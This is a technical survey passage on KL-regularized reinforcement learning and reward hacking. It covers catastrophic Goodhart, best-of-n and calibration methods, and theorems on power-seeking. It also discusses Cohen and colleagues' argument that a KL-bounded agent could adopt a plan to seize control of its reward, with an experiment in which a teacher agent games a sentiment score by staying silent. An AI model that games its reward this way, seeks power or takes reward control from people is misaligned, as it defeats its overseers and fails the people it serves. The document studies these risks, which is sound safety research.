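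They prove similar results for the base policy conditioned on success, defined as a proxy reward above a threshold, so replacing the exponential with a threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the error's tail is somewhat heavier than the basic definition of heavy-tailed requires, and heavy enough compared with the tail of true value, raising the threshold brings average true value back toward the base policy's. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. For the distributions in the example, outputs scoring above 10 have an average true value of about 0.3, and those scoring above 100 about 0.03. If the error were normal with variance 1, the averages would be about 5 and 50.

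The good results depend on the error being independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. In their example, true value is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but almost all the extreme scores still come from mediocre outputs, and raising the score threshold can't push average true value past 1.

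To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores were consistent with light tails, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02 points, so the sequence was far too improbable and too weakly rewarded to be a heavy-tailed exploit.

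These measurements can't rule out heavy-tailed error, because a light-tailed reward only suggests light-tailed error and no search can cover every text. Future rewards may differ, especially if they come from heavy-tailed quantities such as profit. If the error is light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from dependence between error and true value.

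Ordinary reward hacking can still occur when a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The three-answer reward never exceeds 10, yet the posterior policy still gives C almost every time at β = 0.5. How much the bound helps depends on where it is set. Capping every score at 2 would make B and C tie, and C's share would then never exceed 0.1%. But if some answer really were worth 10, the agent would have no reason to prefer it to one worth 2. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

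Designers can also change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this keeps the proxy reward bounded at a fixed divergence. The best policy then reweights the base policy by a power of the reward instead of an exponential, so it is no longer the posterior policy.

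### Choosing among samples

A developer can use a reward without training by drawing several responses from the base policy and choosing among them. *Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which approaches the posterior policy as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods make true value rise and then fall, as training does.

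Ordinary best-of-n gives these results in the three-answer question:

| n | A | B | C | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 65.0% | 0.10% | 1.64 |
| 42 | 1.2% | 98.4% | 0.42% | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | −5.59 |

The peak of 1.94 is far above the posterior policy's best result at any temperature, which is about 1.115. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so C gains no more from a score of 10 than from 2.1. The posterior policy uses the size of the score, so it is much more sensitive to one large error.

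Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which is best-of-n with a random number of samples, and find that it closely matches the posterior policy. At the same expected proxy reward, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the posterior policy's. However, their calculation first converts rewards to percentiles, so that the scores of the base policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They regard this as a minor assumption, but it removes most of C's advantage. A posterior policy that uses raw scores can behave much worse than one that uses percentiles.

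Khalaf and colleagues also state that average true value has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If we add an excellent answer D, with a base probability of one in a million and a proxy reward and true value of 11 each, the posterior policy's average true value is 1.1 at β = 3.7, −8.5 at β = 0.5 and 10.9 at β = 0.1. The claim does hold if true value rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.

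Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point and stops there. For soft best-of-n, that point is the temperature at which the covariance between proxy and true reward is zero. HedgeTune needs a set of responses scored on both rewards, so someone has to supply true rewards at least once.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-n got roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, they trained small proxies on a larger reward model's preferences. Tuning avoided the decline in true reward where there was one, and when the proxy always opposed the true reward, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

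### Calibration with trusted labels

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this approach by also adjusting how much the agent relies on the base policy. Their agent samples from

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)^{\alpha}\,\exp(w\,r(x))$$

where w takes the place of 1/β. They choose α and w to maximize the true reward on a small set of trusted examples. HedgeTune is essentially the special case where α is 1 and w can't be negative.

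Wang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice science questions with a model that answered 63.4% correctly, an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could vary, and 200 trusted examples. The calibrated agent mostly followed the proxy when it was accurate and relied more on the model as the proxy became less accurate. When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the best weight on the proxy, w, was negative, because a score that usually favors wrong answers helps identify answers to avoid. When they ruled out negative weights, w fell to zero and performance returned to about the model's own level.

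A second experiment pooled four language models on school mathematics problems, using each model's probabilities as a score. Calibrated pooling usually beat best-of-n, but it helped little when the candidate answers came from the strongest model, which was already right 81.5% of the time.

Two hundred examples were enough because the proxy's mistakes were common. In the three-answer question, 200 answers sampled from the base policy have a 98% chance of containing no C. The reward would then look perfect, so calibration would increase its weight and make the exploit more likely. HedgeTune has the same weakness if its labeled responses miss the exploit.

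A better choice of examples can help. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a base policy that usually gives a good output but occasionally gives one of many bad outputs that an automated judge overrates. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad output, which together appear once in 1,000 tries. The judge scores each at 1, but its true value is −1. The good output has a score and a true value of 0. At β = 0.1, the posterior policy gives a bad output 96% of the time.

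Suppose experts label some outputs and the developer corrects the judge's score for only those. By one of the paper's theorems, after 70,000 labels on ordinary base-policy outputs, the posterior policy would, with 95% confidence, still give bad outputs at least 72% of the time. Fewer than 1,600 labels can fix the problem if the outputs come from an *envelope distribution*, which favors outputs that would become common if the developer optimized against the judge or a reward close to it. This lets experts check the exploits before the final model learns them.

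Recalibrating the judge with base-policy samples left reward hacking in place, while using envelope samples reduced it, in experiments on writing clinical notes and on *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's score, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say is typically impossible to verify.

### Do softer agents seek less power?

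*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that a version of the tendency toward instrumental convergence, and so toward seeking power, remains even when an agent only favors high-scoring options instead of always taking the best.

They consider a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T is the temperature. This is the posterior policy with a uniform base policy. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. At T = 1, they give these results:

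| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.3% |
| 0 | 2 | over 99.9% |

Survival is more likely than death in four of the six cases, because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die. Surviving counts as seeking power because it keeps more options open. The general theorem applies when a larger set of options contains n copies of a smaller set. A copy is a part of the larger set that can trade places with the smaller set, by swapping outcomes, without changing the full list of options. Suppose the values of any utility function are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way. At every positive temperature, at least n times as many of the shuffled versions make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set as make it more likely to choose from the smaller one.

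The result comes from counting options and doesn't depend on how hard the agent optimizes. Turner and Tadepalli also prove it for agents that minimize utility and for agents that accept any option above a threshold. At T = 100, the Pac-Man agent chooses almost at random, yet it survives about two thirds of the time under all six assignments.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely an agent with a particular reward is to seek power, since designers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

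The proof also needs the base policy to be uniform, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes swaps their probabilities. Suppose the base policy instead leads to death 98% of the time and to the cherry and the apple 1% of the time each. At T = 5, death is more likely than survival under all six assignments. At T = 1, survival is again more likely in four of the six. So a base policy that rarely seeks power can remove the tendency, but only if the temperature is high enough.

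## How much protection does a learned base policy give?

Developers usually get a base policy that rarely does harm by training a model to imitate people, but the model learns only approximately how those people behave. In the three-answer question, the base policy gives C once in 10,000 tries. If the people it learned from would never give C, that rate is a small imitation error, and a reward that is too high for C can make the error large.

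### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The *trusted policy*, τ, is the way those people would act. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even when an agent is close to an imitator of τ and the imitator is close to τ, the agent can be infinitely far from τ.

In their example, a trusted coin always lands tails. The imitator lands heads, say, 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore zero, and the trusted coin's divergence from the imitator is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But the agent's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because the agent sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. This can happen because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences don't guarantee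 that the third is small.

Training a model to predict text reduces KL(τ‖π₀), which averages over things people do. This divergence is large if the model rules out something people do, but it barely increases if the model leaves a little probability on something they never do. For example, giving C once in 10,000 tries adds 0.0001 nats.

The reward can make that tiny error decisive. If we use the trusted policy itself as the base policy at β = 0.5, the posterior probabilities are 55% for A, 45% for B and zero for C, and the average true value is 1.45. If we use the imitator instead, the posterior probability of C is 99.98%.

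Cohen and colleagues don't reject KL divergence, because the obvious alternative, *total variation distance*, is worse. It measures how much probability has to move to turn one policy into another. An agent allowed to move one percentage point will move it to C, even if the base policy is τ and gives C no probability. A finite KL limit would at least rule that out.

### What a careful imitator can't rule out

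The imitator could avoid the problem by giving zero probability to everything the trusted people would never do, but it has no record of what they do in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study this with an idealized imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Bayes' rule then reweights the programs by how well they predict the data.

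Let E be some event that has never happened before. One of the paper's examples is a history in which the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts whatever actions would earn a very high reward. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The data can't change that ratio before E happens, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. Since every program has such a variant, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's probability is on the high-reward plan when E happens.

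An agent that adopts the plan therefore makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as probable as the imitator does. The logarithm of that factor limits the KL divergence for the whole rest of the task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) < \Delta\log 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\pi_0(h)\big) + d$$

K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function that the agent maximizes, and d is a constant for the code that joins the parts together. The remaining term is for a number that tells the program when to stop searching for a better plan. It combines the target score, v, which can be anything below the best achievable score, with the probability that the model gave to the history so far, π₀(h). (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which is also true but looser.)

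Suppose, for illustration, that Δ is 100 bits. The imitator then gives the plan a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so sampling from it would in practice never produce the plan. But the agent's penalty for adopting the plan is at most 69 nats, or 347 points at β = 5. This penalty applies only once, however long the agent then follows the plan. If the plan earns one point per step more than ordinary behavior, the extra points outweigh the penalty after 347 steps.

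The theorem guarantees only that such a policy exists, but we can extend it to the posterior policy, at least when the agent can't change the odds of what it observes. The posterior policy scores at least as well on the KL-regularized objective as any other policy, so its expected reward is at least v − β·Δ·log 2. In this example, if the best plan is worth about 1,000,000 points, the posterior policy's expected reward is at least 999,653. This bound doesn't require the heavy-tailed errors of catastrophic Goodhart, since the theorem assumes a bounded utility.

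More training data helps surprisingly little. The amount of data affects the bound indirectly, through K(E), because more of the simple events have already happened as the history grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "time step T arrives". After a billion steps, the next power of two is 2³⁰, and the exponent 30 fits into five bits. After a billion billion steps, it is 2⁶⁰, and 60 fits into six bits. A billion times as much experience therefore makes the description of this kind of event one bit longer, which adds 0.69 nats to the bound. An agent can imitate people until such an event without using any of its KL budget, then use the whole budget afterwards.

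The search term can also grow with the history, but only slowly. If the history has a probability of around 2^−1,000,000, specifying the exponent takes roughly 20 bits.

To conclude that the plan is harmful, Cohen and colleagues have to add the premise that near-maximal reward is itself a bad sign. In the case that worries them most, the only way to get such reward permanently is to take control of the reward away from people.

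An imitator may be much safer without an optimizer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They start from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes toward good imitation. This is compatible with the theorem, because an imitator is very unlikely to carry out a plan with a probability of one in 10³⁰ unless an optimizer searches for it.

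### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They simulated a conversation in which Mixtral, an openly available model, wrote a student's lines and the agent wrote a teacher's. After each reply from the student, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

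They first tried the usual fixed penalty but couldn't find a size that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from starting to learn. This fits how suddenly the posterior policy changes with β. They therefore built the agent with a hard KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

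The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence takes up so few tokens that many replies fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for that change, and it stayed silent only some of the time. Both agents used most of their budget in the first few turns. After several blank turns, Mixtral assigns a high probability to another, so continuing uses very little of the budget.

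GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | First one judged better | First one judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Under a budget of 10 nats, an agent can show a behavior almost every time only if the base policy shows it in at least about one in e¹⁰, or 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is further from the people in those conversations than from Mixtral's model of them.

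### Total KL or KL per token?

Because the teacher uses its KL budget early in the conversation, the average KL divergence per token is a poor guide to how unusual an agent is. Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. But the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, because a larger part of the conversation now came after the switch to silence.

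A small limit per token can allow a large total over a long output. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 10 nats over a 200-token answer, as much as the smaller budget in the experiment. Over 1,400 tokens it allows 70 nats, enough for the 100-bit plan, and over 100,000 tokens of an agent's work it allows 5,000. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total instead of the per-token limit.

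*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes common implementations in which the penalty for each token is β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the new policy and the reference policy. Adding up these differences over a response is an easy way to estimate its total KL divergence, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, includes that sum in its sample code.

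### How strong is this evidence?

The theory concerns an imitator that nobody can build, because Solomonoff induction would have to consider every possible program. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that if such reasoning fails, we should be wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded. This seems a fair reason for concern, but it doesn't establish how large Δ is for a real language model, and a total budget smaller than Δ·log 2 might still be safe.

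The experiment tests only part of the argument. In the theorem, the harmful plan is easy to describe because "maximize reward" is a short instruction. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for a different reason, so they haven't shown that an agent can find a complicated plan this way. Their agent was also weak, because a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations chose its words. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

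They also could not measure how far the agent was from real teachers. Mixtral learned from much besides good teaching, and some of that text may well contain transcripts with long runs of blank turns. In that case Mixtral would be imitating its data accurately, and the problem would be that the data should not have been trusted. The developer ends up with a silent teacher whether the imitation or the data is at fault, but a better imitator would fix only the first problem.

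Cohen and colleagues' description of all the leading language models as KL-regularized to a purely predictive base policy is out of date. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often a model that has already had instruction training, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length, drops the KL term because such models can move far from where they started anyway. It relies on rewards that a program can check. Without a KL term, the theorem doesn't apply, but the base policy also constrains the agent only as a starting point.

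In a LessWrong discussion titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. In both cases an optimizer exploits a flawed score while staying close to something normal. The reader suggested checking for normality at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of whole conversations. "The teacher said nothing all lesson" would stand out in a summary even if each blank line looked ordinary. The reader added that someone would have to test whether improbable summaries go with bad behavior.

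### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over all the models of the person that it considers possible, so if even one model allows C, the base policy does too. The *pessimistic imitator* in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks the person what to do.

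Suppose that three models of the person are equally plausible.

| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 85% | 14.9% | 0.1% | |
| Model 3 | 92% | 7.99% | 0.01% | |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 89% | 10.96% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 85% | 7.99% | 0% | 7.01% |

With the ordinary imitator as base policy, the posterior at β = 0.5 gives C more than 99.9% of the time. If the pessimistic imitator is used instead, the posterior never gives C at any temperature, because one plausible model assigns C zero probability.

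A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as likely. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true model of the person, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model always stays on the list. The pessimistic imitator, ν, then never gives an action more probability than the person would, and for every policy π

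$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Any agent within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the person, which the ordinary imitator didn't guarantee. If the person would never do something, the agent won't either. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

There may be no policy close to ν, because ν can give every action a probability near zero. The agent must then be free not to act, and ideally somebody is there to answer its questions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the questions become rarer over time. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking has a finite expected value, at most

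$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the true model.

The paper tests the method on an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent's choices, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. Assuming all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper limit for this problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The method did far better than its guarantee here, so the guarantee is of little use for predicting how much help a larger system would need.

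### Why nobody has built one at scale

The guarantee requires the candidates to include the true model of the person, which is unrealistic. It also requires a good choice of α, which depends on the unknown prior weight of that model, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* offers no general advice on estimating it. Even if both requirements are met, an exact version would have to track a vast number of models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small collection of separately trained models might be a step in the right direction, but they don't endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without strong reason to think it covers all the relevant possibilities. If every model in the collection gives C a little probability, the minimum is above zero, and the optimizer can again amplify C's probability.

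The imitator is more likely to need help on longer outputs. Even if the models agree well enough for it to ask only 1% of the time at each token, it would finish a 500-token answer without help less than 1% of the time.

When Cohen presented the imitator online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Paul Christiano raised a deeper worry, that some candidate models might predict people perfectly until a critical moment and then predict a catastrophic action. The number of questions the imitator asks can grow in proportion to how much more prior weight these treacherous models have than the accurate one. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the accurate model took 100 extra bits to specify, if models are a trillion bits long. The treacherous models would then have about 2¹⁰⁰ times as much prior weight, which would make the method unworkable.

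Cohen expected the opposite, since a treacherous model has to work out both the right prediction and when to depart from it, so it should be more complex. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a version that acts only when the models favoring an action outweigh the rest by more than the treacherous ones could account for. Christiano agreed that this settles how many questions are necessary if the person is perfectly predictable. But he thought efficient systems would probably run one model most of the time, so having to run many could multiply the computation needed by the same enormous ratio.

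Their disagreement is about which programs are short, and nobody can check that directly.

Asking for help also limits what the agent can achieve. One LessWrong reader objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Another noted that people can reward a cure for malaria without being able to imagine the steps to it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They hope for performance somewhat above human level without catastrophes, and say they have no route to the best possible performance.

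More recent work keeps the idea of holding back when models disagree or the situation is unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies agents that can ask a mentor in settings where some mistakes are permanent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can only follow a standard policy or do nothing. The agent experiments only when it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic.

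Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, come closest to a method that developers could use with existing models. It assumes that some number s of a group of models are safe, but developers don't need to know which ones. The method draws an output from a randomly chosen model. The probability of accepting that output is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of the probabilities from all the models. After R failed attempts, the method gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

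One test of consensus sampling used an image generator with three sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none over 30 prompts. It gave no answer 37% of the time with one attempt, and always gave one with four. The test was easy, because the corrupted source gave its own pictures a probability of one and all others zero.

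The main obstacle is the same one the pessimistic imitator faces. Two harmless language models can assign very different probabilities to the same long text. Kalai and colleagues warn that the models' overlap may shrink exponentially with length, in which case the method would almost never return an answer. They expect more overlap where the answer's form is tightly constrained, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

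## Do trained systems follow the posterior policy?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the agent matches its posterior policy exactly. A real language model approaches that policy, if at all, through many small changes to its parameters, and it may settle on a different one. The training code may also compute a different penalty from the one in the formula. Many recent training recipes leave out the KL term, so there is no posterior policy to follow.

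### What the training objective tolerates

Maximizing the KL-regularized objective is the same as minimizing KL(q‖π), the divergence of the trained policy q from the posterior π. This divergence is an average over q's own answers, so an answer that q never gives adds nothing to the divergence, even if π gives that answer often.

For the three-answer question at β = 1, the posterior policy gives A 45% of the time, B 14% and C 41%. Training could miss this target in very different ways.

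| Trained policy | KL(q‖π), nats | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the posterior | 0 | −3.36 |
| Never gives C, keeps the ratio of A to B | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| Always gives C | 0.89 | −10 |

The two failures score only 0.53 and 0.89 points below the maximum, but one is a good agent and the other deletes files every time. Missing the target can therefore make an agent safer or more dangerous, and we can't tell which from the size of the shortfall.

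Researchers call KL(q‖π) the *reverse KL* and KL(π‖q) the *forward KL*. The forward KL is infinite for both failures, because each assigns zero probability to an answer that the posterior can give. Many papers blame the reverse KL for *mode collapse*, the loss of variety that worried Korbak and colleagues. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a common sign of mode collapse, in which a model gets better at solving problems in one attempt but worse at solving them in many attempts.

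### Is the target already collapsed?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues dispute this explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). They point out that minimizing the reverse KL makes a model drop part of its target only if the model is too simple to match all of it. A single bell curve can't match a target with several peaks, so it fits only one of them, but a model that can set each probability separately can reproduce the whole target with either kind of KL.

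In their view, the target itself is often collapsed. Suppose two texts are equally likely under the base policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the posterior makes the better text e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. A model that produces only the better text therefore matches its target almost perfectly.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, on the grounds that the posterior gives every answer some probability. That premise is correct, but an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

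GX-Chen and colleagues also checked whether trained policies follow the formula. In a small simulation, one group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1 but was less likely under the base policy. The formula predicts that the preferred group changes at a β of about 0.13, and in the trained policies it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The fit was worse for a 3-billion-parameter language model trained to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Since the rewards tie, the posterior keeps the base model's odds at every temperature. But with an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored. The posterior could explain those runs only if the base model almost never produced 2, and it couldn't explain any run that settled on 2. At least some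 of the collapse therefore probably came from the training process.

### When the model can't represent the target

With a yes-or-no reward, the posterior approaches the conditioned base policy as β falls, so in theory a low temperature preserves variety among the successful answers. Dymetman argues in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a real model will often collapse anyway. For any two policies q and q′,

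$$J(q') - J(q) = \big[\text{pass}(q') - \text{pass}(q)\big] - \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(q'\|\pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0)\big]$$

where pass(q) is the share of q's answers that succeed. As β falls, even a tiny advantage in pass rate outweighs any difference in distance from the base policy. A model can reach a pass rate near 100% by memorizing one correct text. Matching the conditioned base policy is much harder, since the model has to get the odds right at every point where correct texts diverge. If it can't do that without sometimes failing, the objective prefers the memorized text.

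Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last numbers match, so 9 of the 27 sequences pass. The base policy produces a passing sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each number based only on the previous one, so the last number can't depend directly on the first.

| β | Most common sequences | Entropy (nats) |
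|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) | 0.04 |

The conditioned base policy has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, and about half of its answers are passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. If such a model always passes, each middle number must lead to one particular last number, so the model can produce at most three sequences. It can produce three by choosing a first number and copying it twice. With suitable odds for the first number, this policy passes as often as "always 000" and stays closer to the base policy, so it scores higher at every positive β. The drop from three sequences to one must therefore come from the optimization getting stuck.

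Dymetman found a similar problem with a model that could represent the target. When training started from the base policy at a low β, the strong early pull toward passing made the model collapse to a single sequence before it got near the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

Preserving variety can also lower the pass rate. Among the restricted models, the one with the lowest forward KL from the conditioned base policy passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base policy. A developer who needs correct answers would reasonably prefer the collapsed model. Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. A toy example with 27 sequences can't show how large the effect is in a language model.

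In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to find paths through a graph. Without a KL penalty, the network's answers kept losing variety even after it solved every training problem. The reward could no longer improve by then, so this loss came from the training process. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

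### Other ways to match a target

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, directly use the conditioned base policy as the training target. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and tested it on 200 new problems.

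With one attempt per problem, ordinary GRPO without a KL term did much better than the base model, but by 16 attempts the base model had overtaken it. On one problem, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times. With α = 0.25, the new method solved more problems in 256 attempts than any other method tested. Its accuracy on single attempts was higher than the base model's but lower than GRPO's. Setting α close to 1 closed the gap with GRPO but lost some variety. GRPO with a fairly strong KL penalty, β = 0.1, also kept most hard problems solvable. The new method is unstable at low α unless the developer limits extreme values in training. The evidence comes from one task and one base model.

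Kruszewski and colleagues blame the reverse KL for the loss of variety, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target. Both can be right in different settings. The target itself is concentrated when rewards vary and β is tiny. But when every correct proof earns the same reward, the target is as varied as the base model's correct proofs, so any further loss of variety must come from training. In the Lean experiment, the GRPO runs that collapsed most had β = 0, so they had no posterior to match.

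GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the target by changing the reward. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* or MARA, picks a threshold for a good answer and finds the good answer z that the base policy is most likely to give. Every good answer x then receives the reward

$$\bar r(x) = r(z) + \beta\big[\log\pi_0(z) - \log\pi_0(x)\big]$$

The extra term exactly cancels the base policy's preference, so the posterior gives all good answers the same probability. In the task with 1 and 2, many runs produced both numbers about equally often without losing accuracy. On creative questions, MARA raised the score given by a separate reward model to between 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. Its answers fell into more distinct types, but one measure of variety in meaning remained below the base model's. In a drug-design task, MARA found about 6,800 distinct high-scoring molecules,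 compared with 6,600 for a leading method. With a stricter score threshold, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

Other methods encourage variety during training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of answers and pushes the model's relative preferences within the group toward proportions given by exp(r/temperature). On hard optimization puzzles, this raised solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% with text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. The method can't restore an answer that the model no longer samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the model's current probability of the outcome. Without a KL term, this leads to probabilities proportional to reward. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the reverse KL but reshapes the base policy in the penalty, and reports gains on mathematics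 problems with single and repeated attempts.

These papers treat a high reward as a sign of a good answer. That assumption fails if a rare answer gets a high reward by mistake, as in the three-answer question.

| Target | Share of C |
|---|---|
| Posterior policy at β = 5 | 0.06% |
| Conditioned base policy, if B and C pass | 0.1% |
| MARA at β = 5, if B and C count as good | 10.7% |
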